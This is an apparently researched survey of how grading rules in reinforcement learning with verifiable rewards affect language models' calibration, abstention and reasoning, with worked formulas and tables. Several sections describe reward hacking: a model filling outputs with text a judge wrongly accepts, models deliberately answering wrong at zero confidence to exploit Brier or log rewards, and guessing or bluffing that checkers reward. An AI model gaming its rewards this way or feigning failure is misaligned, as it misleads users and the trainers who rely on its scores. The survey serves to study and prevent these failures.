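# How grading rules in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards affect a model's honesty about uncertainty

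## How checkable tasks are graded, and what honesty about uncertainty means

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check, chiefly mathematics, programming and factual questions. The model attempts each task several times, the program scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an openly documented recipe for training language models. Older methods scored responses with a second model trained on human preferences. RLVR replaces that model with a program that gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and nothing otherwise. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI used such rewards to raise a model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. Most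 open reasoning models now rely on the method.

The grading rule is the function that turns a checked response into a reward number. Training favours whatever the rule rewards, so the choice of rule can affect a model's accuracy, how often it guesses, how confident it says it is in an answer, and whether its working supports its conclusion.

### One question from start to finish

Suppose a model is asked "How many positive divisors does 360 have?", to which the answer is 24. It writes sixteen solutions, the number DeepSeek-AI used, each with some working and a final answer in a box. Nine boxes contain 24, five contain another number and two contain "I don't know". The checker compares each box with the answer key and gives the nine correct solutions a reward of 1 and the other seven, including the two abstentions, a reward of 0. The training algorithm, often group relative policy optimization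 (GRPO), compares each reward with the average for the sixteen and adjusts the model to make above-average solutions more likely and below-average ones less likely. In the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run, each step covered 32 questions, or 512 solutions, and the run lasted 10,400 steps.

The checker in this example checks only the final answer, not the working. One solution may factorise 360 and count its divisors correctly, while another lists only twenty divisors but still answers 24, and both receive a reward of 1. DeepSeek-AI chose this approach because it believed human reasoning patterns might limit what the model could discover. It added only a format reward for placing the reasoning between marked tags. An abstention receives the same reward as a wrong number, which is why so much of the debate about RLVR and honesty concerns guessing.

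### How the checkers work, and how they err

A maths checker extracts the final answer, puts it into a standard form and tests whether it equals the reference. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of checker errors and found that rule-based maths checkers almost never accept a wrong answer but reject about 7% to 14% of right ones. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote correct answers without changing their meaning and ran them through four widely used checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. A trailing full stop or a line break caused many of the rejections. One of the four also accepted 10,001 where the answer was 10,000, because it tolerated a relative error of one in ten thousand.

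For code, the checker runs the program against unit tests, which are sample inputs with known correct outputs. Tests tend to be too lenient, since a program can pass all of them and still fail on an input they don't cover. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of MBPP, a set of short Python problems, in which the original tests accepted 15.3% of the sampled programs that a larger test suite rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong.

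Question answering has two kinds of checker. The simpler one looks for a string match with the reference answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used it in *Beyond Binary Rewards* to train on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. The other is a language model acting as judge, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) prescribes for free-form answers. Judge models handle paraphrase better. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) compared graders on 240 replies. A judge model agreed with carefully reviewed labels on 97.1% of them, and a string-matching grader on 83.8%. But a model in training can learn to produce text that a judge wrongly accepts. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of outputs ended up as the words "Thought Process:", which the judge had been approving.

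These errors matter for honesty in two ways. A checker with no category for declining to answer cannot reward it, whereas the judge template in Moon's experiment has a separate "not attempted" grade. And a model that is trained to state its probability of being right instead learns its probability of being *marked* right. These probabilities differ when the checker marks a correct answer wrong because of a stray full stop.

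### Three kinds of honesty

"Honesty about uncertainty" here covers three behaviours, which researchers can measure without settling whether a model has beliefs or intentions. A model's stated confidence is honest when it matches how often its answers are right. Its choice between guessing and abstaining is honest, in a practical sense, when it answers if it is likely enough to be right and abstains otherwise. Its reasoning is honest when the written steps support the final answer.

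A model can report its confidence accurately but fail to abstain when it should, or the reverse. For example, a model might date an obscure treaty to 1764 and add "30% confident". If about 30% of the answers it labels this way are right, its confidence is accurate. But if the user has explained that a wrong date is far worse than none, the model should still have declined to answer. Another model might answer only questions it nearly always gets right, but write "60%" beside every answer. This model abstains sensibly but understates its reliability.

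Something like the treaty case happens in practice. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer earned one point, an abstention nothing, and a wrong answer a penalty of up to 100 points. At a penalty of 10, answering raises the expected score only if the model's confidence is above about 91%. On a very hard exam benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67% under penalties of 10 or more, yet the models tested answered almost every question. GPT-5-mini's score, scaled for the size of the penalty, was −0.54. It would have scored −0.09 by abstaining whenever its stated confidence was too low to justify answering, so that confidence contained useful information that had little effect on its decisions to answer. The stated confidence was also too high, since abstaining on every question would have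 scored zero.

A model can reach the right answer with appropriate confidence and still reason badly. Suppose a model asked to simplify 16/64 cancels the two sixes and writes 1/4, with 99% confidence. The answer is right, the confidence is appropriate and there was no reason to abstain, but the method is invalid. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, give this cancellation as an example of numerical coincidence, one of six patterns they found in correct solutions with unsound working. In another, the model finds *x* = −5 where the true value is 5, but the question asks for |*x*|, so the error doesn't affect the answer. Their "miracle steps" are sudden jumps to the right result after working that does not lead there. Accepting any of these solutions is a false positive if the designer wanted to reward valid reasoning,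 but not if the designer wanted to reward only correct results.

### Stated confidence and token probability

Studies of confidence measure different things. Some ask the model to write a probability beside its answer. Others compute the probability that the model assigned to the answer's tokens (words or parts of words) as it produced them. The evidence suggests that the written probability is not a report of the token probability. In the experiments of *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), interventions on the internal activity that produces the answer did not drive the stated confidence, which seems to come from a separate assessment after the answer has been produced.

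A model's stated confidence can be much higher than its token probability. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested five small models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. Stated confidence averaged 25 to 60 percentage points above token probability on the same questions, and 60 to 78 points above accuracy.

Token probability has problems too, because it depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each model's answer fixed and changed only the preceding prompt. The average token probability was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing the prompt changed whether stated confidence or token probability was better calibrated.

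Reasoning models do much of their deciding before the final answer, so the probability of the answer token captures only part of their uncertainty (*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, 2026). A finding that RLVR raises token probabilities therefore does not establish that the confidence expressed in the text users read also rises. Some researchers use other signals, such as the probability of "yes" when the model is asked whether its answer is correct, or the agreement among repeated samples.

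### Measuring it

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. It is usually measured by expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort answers by confidence, usually into ten groups, and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group. Here are ten invented answers.

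| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 70% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 30% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The ECE is 0.06 + 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.18, where zero would be perfect.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81, and the ten answers average 0.258. Unlike ECE, the Brier score can be calculated without grouping answers. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) notes that it also penalises a failure to tell right answers from wrong ones, which ECE does not.

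AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only that last ability. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The table has 24 possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 11 and ties in 8, so the AUROC is 15/24, or about 0.63. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. AUROC depends only on how the confidences rank, so a model that wrote 51% beside every right answer and 50% beside every wrong one would score 1.

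ECE can fall just because accuracy rises, which is a serious flaw for studies of training, since training is supposed to raise accuracy. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a model that gives every answer the same confidence *q*. If its accuracy *a* is lower than *q*, its ECE is *q* − *a*. If the model states 90% confidence in every answer while its accuracy rises from 40% to 70%, its ECE drops from 0.50 to 0.20 and its Brier score from 0.49 to 0.25, although its stated confidence is as uninformative as before.

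In Damani and colleagues' experiments on HotpotQA, answer-only training raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0% and lowered ECE from 0.53 to 0.37. The lower ECE is misleading as a sign of better calibration, because AUROC also fell, from 0.54 to 0.50. The trained model's ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, the same as its error rate, as they would be if it stated 100% confidence in every answer.

One remedy, from Yang and colleagues, is to compare two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also reports positive calibration error, which counts only the groups where confidence exceeds accuracy. This isolates overconfidence, but it too can decrease simply because accuracy rises. ECE is much easier to interpret when reported with accuracy and AUROC.

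To measure abstention, *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides responses into right answers, abstentions and wrong answers. The share of abstentions is the abstention rate, and the share of wrong answers is the hallucination rate, so even a simple mistake counts as a hallucination. The truthfulness score is a weighted sum of the three shares, by default accuracy minus the hallucination rate. Out of 100 questions, a model with 50 right and 50 wrong scores 0. One with 42 right, 18 wrong and 40 abstentions scores 24, despite its lower accuracy. But a model that declines all 100 questions also scores 0, the same as the model that got half of them right. Different weights would rank these two models differently.

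A high abstention rate also doesn't prove good judgement, because it can depend on the prompt's wording. Moon told twelve versions of small open models to answer only if their probability of being right was above a stated threshold. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

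### Five families of grading rule

The rules that researchers have tried fall into five families:

- Answer-only reward pays for a right final answer and gives nothing for any other response, abstentions included.
- Partial credit pays a fraction of the reward for a partly right answer, such as a program that passes some of its tests.
- Abstention credit makes "I don't know" worth more than a wrong answer and, usually, less than a right one.
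- Confidence scoring has the model write a probability beside its answer and pays according to how well that number fits the outcome.
- Reasoning-based grading scores the steps as well as the result, often against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria with points.

Theory is one of three kinds of evidence about how grading rules affect a model's honesty about uncertainty. It can identify which response earns the highest average reward under a given rule, and so reveal a bad incentive before training. But it cannot guarantee that a model trained with limited data and an imperfect checker will learn to give that response.

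Researchers can test what a grading rule does in practice by training the same starting model on the same data with the same algorithm, changing only the rule. They can then attribute differences in behaviour to the rule. Wei and colleagues did this to compare rewards that scored abstentions differently from wrong answers with rewards that scored them the same. Their main experiments used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and Damani and colleagues used one with 7 billion, so applying the results to the largest systems takes some extrapolation.

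Released models provide evidence at full scale, but the causes of their behavior are harder to identify. According to *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), the developers of frontier reasoning models have not documented their reward functions. Even when developers publish the training recipe, the cause can be unclear. After its first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1 went through supervised fine-tuning and then a second round that added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. Overconfidence in the finished model could have come from any of these stages.

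## Theory: what each grading rule makes it best to say

Suppose a model has a chance *p* of answering a question correctly. Under a given grading rule, each response it could write (a bare answer, an answer with a confidence attached, "I don't know") has an expected reward, which is its average reward over many questions like this one. The theory is a comparison of those averages. The chance *p* describes the model's uncertainty, since the answer itself is either right or wrong once the model has written it. Damani and colleagues note that a predictor with limited information or computing power can be unsure about something that is already settled.

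### Guessing under answer-only reward

Under answer-only reward, answering earns *p* on average and declining earns nothing, so answering is better whenever *p* is above zero. A model asked for a stranger's birthday can name a date at random and earn 1/365 on average, or about 0.003.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the model believes about the answer. They assume that there are finitely many plausible responses, that at least one is correct, and that every abstention scores 0. The responses' chances of being correct therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one response has a chance above zero and beats every abstention. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the preprint of the same work, adds that a search engine doesn't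 remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

The proof doesn't cover questions with no right answer. If the checker gives every response to them 0, the rule favors neither guessing nor declining. The proof also ranks responses without measuring the gap between them, which is tiny for the birthday question.

Kalai and colleagues aim the argument mainly at benchmarks. Developers use benchmark scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms, and to decide which models to deploy, so a scoring rule can favour guessing even if nobody trains on it. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies on a ten-point scale, and under the grading instructions "I don't know" could score lower than a fair reply that contains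 hallucinations.

Two OpenAI models illustrate the problem on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but if each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, it would score −56.2 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini would score −4.8.

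In *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, OpenAI grants that evaluations do not themselves cause hallucinations but argues that they encourage guessing. The link between grading and guessing is much more direct in RLVR, because the score is the training reward.

Kalai and colleagues also trace errors to pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. They prove that a well-calibrated model's error rate when generating responses is at least roughly twice its error rate when judging whether a given response is valid. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, this implies that if 20% of the facts appear only once in the training data, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of them wrong, even if the data contain no mistakes.

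*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that the incentive argument presupposes a choice between answering and withholding, when a language model only ever generates text. But "I don't know" is also text, and GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions. Reinforcement learning works by making some outputs more likely than others, which doesn't require the model to deliberate about its options.

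*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) identifies a more serious gap in the work of Kalai and colleagues, who name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but do not separate the two empirically. Their theorem shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of any model's guessing it explains.

### Putting a price on errors

The obvious remedy is to make a wrong answer cost something. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. Answering then earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is above zero when *p*(1 + *L*) is greater than *L*. The abstention threshold is therefore

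*t* = *L*/(1 + *L*).

A model does best by answering when *p* is above *t* and declining when *p* is below *t*. The example below uses a model with a 60% chance of being right.

| Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Average reward for answering at *p* = 0.6 | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | Decline |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | Decline |

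(The preprint gives a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold. That is a slip, and the published version has 3.)

A designer can get the same thresholds without negative numbers by giving 1 point for a right answer, *t* points for an abstention and 0 for an error. If abstaining scores 0.75, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues prefer this version in their tests because it is easier to understand.

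More generally, if a right answer scores *r*, an abstention *a* and a wrong answer *w*, the threshold for answering is (*a* − *w*)/(*r* − *w*). So a penalty for errors doesn't discourage guessing if abstentions get the same penalty. For example, a rule that gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else has a threshold of zero, as does the answer-only rule, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise.

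### Open rubrics

No single value of *L* suits every question. Making up what an acronym stands for does little harm, but making up an elevator's capacity could do a lot. A model trained to decline when its confidence is below 50% would guess too readily about the elevator and perhaps decline too often about the acronym.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. They suggest adding an instruction that begins "Answer only if you are > *t* confident" and then lists the points for right answers, errors and abstentions. With *t* set to zero, the instruction would be to make a best guess. Some human exams already work like this. India's JEE, an engineering entrance exam, deducts marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did, and states the penalty in its instructions.

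When the penalty for a wrong answer is stated, a single model can be best under every penalty by answering whenever its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold. The preprint calls this behavioural calibration. Benchmark designers can then choose thresholds somewhat arbitrarily, or even at random, because the model is told which one applies. If the penalty is hidden, they have to agree on the correct one, since a model that suits one penalty will be wrong for another.

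Specialised hallucination tests have existed for years, but a model that does well on them may still look worse on the benchmarks that developers compete over. Kalai and colleagues therefore also want open-rubric versions of the main benchmarks, including SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software problems. In their trial with four leading models, a simple technique for reducing hallucinations no longer reduced accuracy when the questions had open rubrics.

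They acknowledge that people rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when asking a question. A model that follows stated thresholds perfectly would therefore still have to judge how careful to be when someone asks about a drug dose. Ordinary benchmarks with sensible but hidden penalties would test that judgement, if people could agree on the penalties.

### Paying for an honest number

Abstention shows only whether a model's confidence is above or below a threshold. Under confidence scoring, the model can report whether it is 55% or 95% sure, and a user may act differently in each case.

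The reward that Damani and colleagues propose is correctness minus the Brier score. If the model answers with stated confidence *q*, it earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² when the answer is right and −*q*² when it is wrong. Its average reward is

*p*(1 − (1 − *q*)²) − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The last form shows that the reward has both properties the designers wanted. The model controls *q*, and the squared gap between *q* and *p* can only reduce the expected reward, so the best report is *q* = *p*. An honest model then earns *p*² on average, which rises with *p*, so the best answer is the one most likely to be right.

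If a model has a 30% chance of being right and reports a confidence of 0.3, its reward is 0.51 when it is right and −0.09 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.09. If it reports 0.9 instead, its reward is 0.99 when it is right and −0.81 when it is wrong. Because wrong answers are more than twice as common as right ones, the average falls to −0.27.

With an answer-only reward, this model would receive an average reward of 0.3 whatever confidence it wrote. The reward doesn't favor overstatement or any other level of confidence, so whatever the model already tends to write can persist or drift.

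The combined reward never makes declining the best choice, provided the checker treats an abstention as a wrong answer at zero confidence. An abstention then earns 0, while an honest attempt earns *p*², which is higher whenever the model has any chance of being right. The model should therefore always attempt an answer and report low confidence if necessary. Whether that is good enough depends on the reader, since some people ignore low-confidence warnings, as Kalai and colleagues point out. They also note that a model could be wrong every time, report 0% every time and have no calibration error. A designer who wants the model to abstain below some confidence level can reward abstention separately. If an abstention earns 0.25, declining is better than an honest attempt when *p*² is below 0.25, meaning *p* is below 50%.

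The squared term also means the model gains less from improving on hard questions and more from improving on easy ones. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, compared with 0.1 under answer-only reward. Raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17.

### When a wrong answer pays

A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. The Brier score is one of many proper rules. When a designer adds a proper rule to a correctness reward, the result depends on which rule and weight they choose, because a model can be perfectly calibrated by deliberately giving wrong answers and reporting zero confidence in them.

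If the reward consists only of the Brier term, a model that honestly reports its probability *p* of being right loses *p*(1 − *p*) on average. This loss is zero when the model is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, so on any question it might miss, it does best by writing nonsense with 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking.

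Adding a correctness reward fixes the problem only if that reward is large enough. Suppose a designer who cares about calibration doubles the Brier term. An honest attempt now earns

*p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*) = *p*(2*p* − 1)

on average, which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. At *p* = 0.3 it is −0.12. A deliberate error at zero confidence earns 0, so the model does better by throwing the question away.

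The model can also raise its reward by failing on purpose only some of the time. Under the doubled rule, a model with a 20% chance of answering correctly earns −0.12 on average if it tries its best and reports 0.2. If it writes gibberish half the time and reports 0.1, its report is still accurate, and it earns −0.08. If it fails every time and reports 0, it earns 0.

At any weight, the logarithmic score can make a deliberate error more rewarding than an honest attempt. The score is ln *q* for a right answer and ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, so the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence *q* approaches zero. With an ordinary correctness reward added, an honest attempt has a higher expected reward than a deliberate error only when *p* is above about 0.65. Reducing the weight of the logarithmic term lowers this threshold, but never to zero.

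| Reward | Honest attempt, *p* = 0.3 | Honest attempt, *p* = 0.7 | Deliberate error at (almost) 0% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Brier score alone, negated | −0.21 | −0.21 | 0 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | −0.12 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | −0.31 | 0.09 | 0 |

This kind of hacking could be hard to spot because a model that gives up only on hard questions may still improve on average, if its gains on easy ones are large enough. Tan and colleagues found the behaviour in training runs with small models.

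### The conditions for a safe rule

Damani and colleagues give a test for rewards of the form "λ for a right answer, minus a proper score *S*", where lower values of *S* are better. Write *S*(*p*, 1) for the score of a right answer at confidence *p* and *S*(*p*, 0) for that of a wrong one. The honest average is then

*W*(*p*) = λ*p* − *p S*(*p*, 1) − (1 − *p*) *S*(*p*, 0).

To rule out deliberate failure, *W* must never fall as *p* rises. Because *S* is proper, the derivative of *W* simplifies to λ − *S*(*p*, 1) + *S*(*p*, 0), so the rule is safe if *S*(*p*, 1) − *S*(*p*, 0) never exceeds λ. For the Brier score, this difference is (1 − *p*)² − *p*², or 1 − 2*p*, which is at most 1, so a correctness reward of λ = 1 is just enough. For the logarithmic score, the difference is ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), which grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, so no finite λ is large enough.

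Tan and colleagues generalise this to rewards in which the bonus for being right can itself depend on confidence. Their rule pays *f*(*c*) for a right answer at confidence *c* and *g*(*c*) for a wrong one, where both functions are smooth. They prove that it encourages both honest reporting and best effort exactly when three conditions hold:

- *f*′(*c*)/(*c* − 1) and *g*′(*c*)/*c* are equal at every confidence between 0 and 1. Call their common value *h*(*c*).
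- *h*(*c*) is never positive.
- As confidence approaches zero, a right answer pays at least as much as a wrong one.

The first condition follows from requiring that honesty be best. A model with chance *p* of being right has an expected reward of *p f*(*c*) + (1 − *p*)*g*(*c*). For this to peak at *c* = *p*, its slope there must be zero, so *p f*′(*p*) + (1 − *p*)*g*′(*p*) = 0, which rearranges to the equality. The second condition makes that point a maximum rather than a minimum. It also means that greater confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises the reward for a wrong one.

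The third condition prevents deliberate failure. When the first condition holds, the honest average rises with *c* at the rate *f*(*c*) − *g*(*c*). Since *f* never falls and *g* never rises, this gap is smallest near zero confidence. If a right answer scores at least as much as a wrong one there, it does so at every confidence level, so a better chance of being right never lowers the honest average.

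Correctness minus the Brier score meets these conditions, because *h* is always −2 and right and wrong answers both score 0 at zero confidence. Doubling the Brier term makes *h* −4, which is still allowed, but the rule then fails the third condition because a right answer at zero confidence scores −1 while a wrong one scores 0. Tan and colleagues show that the rule is safe only if the weight on the Brier term is at most 1.

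Answer-only reward also passes, but only weakly. Its *h* is zero, so all confidence reports are equally good and the honest one ties for best. If *h* is strictly negative, the honest report is the single best one.

The logarithmic score becomes usable if the designer bounds it. In one of Tan and colleagues' rules, the weight on the logarithm was about 0.19. With that weight, a model could earn more reward by failing than by succeeding only if it stated a confidence below 1/203, and the lowest confidence it could express was 1/202.

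### From thresholds to scores

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), confidence scoring is an average of abstention credit.

The derivation starts with a threshold rule that gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2*t* − 1 for an abstention. By the general formula above, its threshold is *t*. The model writes an answer and a confidence *q*, and a program submits the answer if *t* ≤ *q* and abstains otherwise. The final reward is the average over all values of *t* from 0 to 1, weighted equally.

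Thresholds up to *q* make up a share *q* of the range. There the program submits the answer, which contributes +*q* if it is right and −*q* if it is wrong. Over the remaining thresholds the program abstains, and the average of 2*t* − 1 contributes *q* − *q*². The totals are:

- for a right answer, *q* + *q* − *q*² = 1 − (1 − *q*)²
- for a wrong answer, −*q* + *q* − *q*² = −*q*²

This equals correctness minus the Brier score. Writing "30%" is equivalent to answering at every threshold up to 0.3 and declining at every higher one. A model that writes "90%" when its chance of being correct is 30% is therefore also answering at the thresholds between 0.3 and 0.9, where it should decline, and the squared penalty adds up the losses from those answers.

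The scale of the rewards affects an average over thresholds, because a threshold with larger rewards counts for more. At any single threshold, a designer can stretch or shift all three rewards together without changing the best decision. If the designer starts instead from Kalai and colleagues' rewards of 1, 0 and −*t*/(1 − *t*), the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as *t* approaches 1. The average is then *q* for a right answer and *q* + ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one.

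Tan and colleagues call this rule the Brier-log hybrid. A model still scores best on average by reporting its true confidence, but the hybrid penalizes confident mistakes much more. The penalty for a wrong answer at 99% confidence is 0.98 under the Brier rule and about 3.6 under the hybrid. Tan and colleagues credit the hybrid to *BAS* (2026), which uses the same idea of weighing decisions across thresholds to evaluate models. *BAS* reports that models with similar ECE can get very different scores, because a few extremely overconfident errors have a large effect on the score.

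Tan and colleagues also prove the converse. Every rule that meets their three conditions is a weighted average of threshold rules, plus fixed bonuses for right and wrong answers. The bonus for a right answer must be at least as large as the bonus for a wrong one. Choosing among safe confidence rules therefore means choosing which thresholds matter most.

The weights affect what a model should report only when it is unsure of *p*. If the true chance is 50%, the penalty under the Brier rule is 0.04 for reporting either 30% or 70%. Under the hybrid, it is about 0.03 for reporting 30% and 0.06 for 70%, so a model that is unsure does better to err on the low side. That might suit a medical assistant, where a confident mistake can be harmful.

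### What the proofs assume

The proofs assume the model knows *p*, but a real model has only an estimate. Suppose it estimates its chance of being right at 80% when the true chance is 50%. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, it expects to gain 0.2 points by answering but actually loses 1 point on average. No rule can make the model report knowledge it lacks, but a proper score can penalize the discrepancy each time, which gives training something to correct.

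They also assume a checker that makes no errors. If the checker rejects one in ten right answers, a model with a 60% chance of being right has a 54% chance of a pass, and reporting 54% confidence earns the highest expected score. A checker that accepts wrong answers encourages bluffing. If it accepts 5% of them and the penalty for a failed answer is 1, a model with a 48% chance of being right has a 50.6% chance of a pass. Answering then scores better on average than abstaining, even though 48% is below the 50% threshold.

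The preprint's framework also requires every answer to be wholly right or wholly wrong. It doesn't cover a program that passes seven of ten tests, so partial credit needs a separate analysis. It counts a biography with one wrong date as an error, just like a biography that is entirely invented. "Probably in the 1760s" might be the most useful and honest reply to a question about a treaty, but such a hedged answer has no natural place among the three categories of right, wrong and abstained.

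Finally, training may not teach the model to give the response that is provably best. Wu and colleagues tested the open-rubric idea directly by drawing a random threshold for each training question, telling the model what it was and rewarding it accordingly. In theory the model should have declined to answer more often as the threshold rose, but its abstention rate barely changed. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a training method that does teach models to adapt to the stated threshold, so the first model seems to have failed because of how it was trained, not because of what the rule rewarded.

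## Theory: how the training process changes the result

A grading rule determines which response scores highest on average, but training relies on a few responses sampled from the model, and each update changes parameters shared across all questions. The model can therefore end up with a policy (its overall pattern of responses) that scores well below the best one possible under the rule.

### Eight samples under GRPO

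GRPO makes each response more or less likely according to its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a model responds to one question eight times and gives two right answers, two abstentions and four wrong answers.

| Reward for right / abstaining / wrong | Average reward | Standard deviation | Advantage: right | Advantage: abstaining | Advantage: wrong |
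|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / −1 | −0.50 | 0.87 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| +1 / 0 / −1 | −0.25 | 0.83 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| +1 / 0 / −3 | −1.25 | 1.79 | +1.26 | +0.70 | −0.98 |

Under the first rule, an abstention and a wrong answer have the same advantage, so training discourages both equally. Under the second, training makes abstaining more likely on this question, though it reinforces each right answer five times as strongly.

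The second rule doesn't always encourage abstention. If a group of *G* responses contains *R* right answers and *W* wrong ones, the average reward is (*R* − *W*)/*G*. An abstention earns 0, which is above average only when *W* is greater than *R*. In a group with four right answers, two abstentions and two errors, the average is 0.25, so training makes the abstentions less likely.

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −*L* and abstaining scores 0. In a group with *R* right and *W* wrong answers, abstaining scores above the group average when *LW* is greater than *R*. This is equivalent to *R*/(*R* + *W*) being less than *L*/(1 + *L*), which is the abstention threshold *t*. GRPO therefore applies the intended threshold, but to the accuracy observed in a handful of samples. If a model with a 60% chance of being right makes six attempts at a question and abstains on two, wrong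 answers outnumber right ones about 18% of the time. With a penalty of 1, the update then encourages abstaining even though answering has the higher expected score. Over many groups, such errors tend to cancel.

GRPO scores only the responses the model samples, so a group without abstentions teaches the model nothing directly about abstaining. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, their rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question, even though abstaining would have earned more. A model that abstains 1% of the time produces an abstention in about 8% of groups of eight. When a group has no abstention, the model's tendency to abstain can still change, but only as a side effect of updates to other responses and other questions.

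### When normalisation cancels the penalty

Dividing by the standard deviation can erase the effect of the designer's chosen penalty size. In a group of four abstentions and four wrong answers, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 100. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* taught models to follow stated thresholds with a method that omits the division for this reason, as Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) note in *Honesty Is a Race*.

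*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a model that has nearly stopped answering. A group of eight responses then rarely contains more than one answer. That answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. The two cancel out at 50% accuracy, so training encourages the model to answer any question it gets right more than half the time, even if the designer chose a penalty of 4.5 to set the threshold at 82%.

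On questions where the model's accuracy is between 50% and 82%, training discourages answering when answers are common, as the designer intended, but encourages it when they are rare. In Che and colleagues' analysis, the two effects balance when the model answers on the order of once per group, so the size of the group, rather than the penalty, determines how often the model abstains on these questions.

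### Whether answer-only training favours a single response

Ma and colleagues argue that answer-only training inherently produces overconfidence. Their first proposition is that, unless the objective also rewards variety, every optimal policy gives all its probability to one correct response, including its reasoning. The proof relies on the fact that expected accuracy, which is the sum of the probabilities of all correct responses, reaches its maximum when a single correct response has probability 1.

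Some optimal policies are at those corners and use a single response, but others mix several, so the proposition is too strong. Suppose a model counts the divisors of 360 by factorising half the time and by listing them the other half, and always gets 24. It is right every time, so no policy can score higher. Ma and colleagues show in their own appendix that any mixture of correct responses is equally good.

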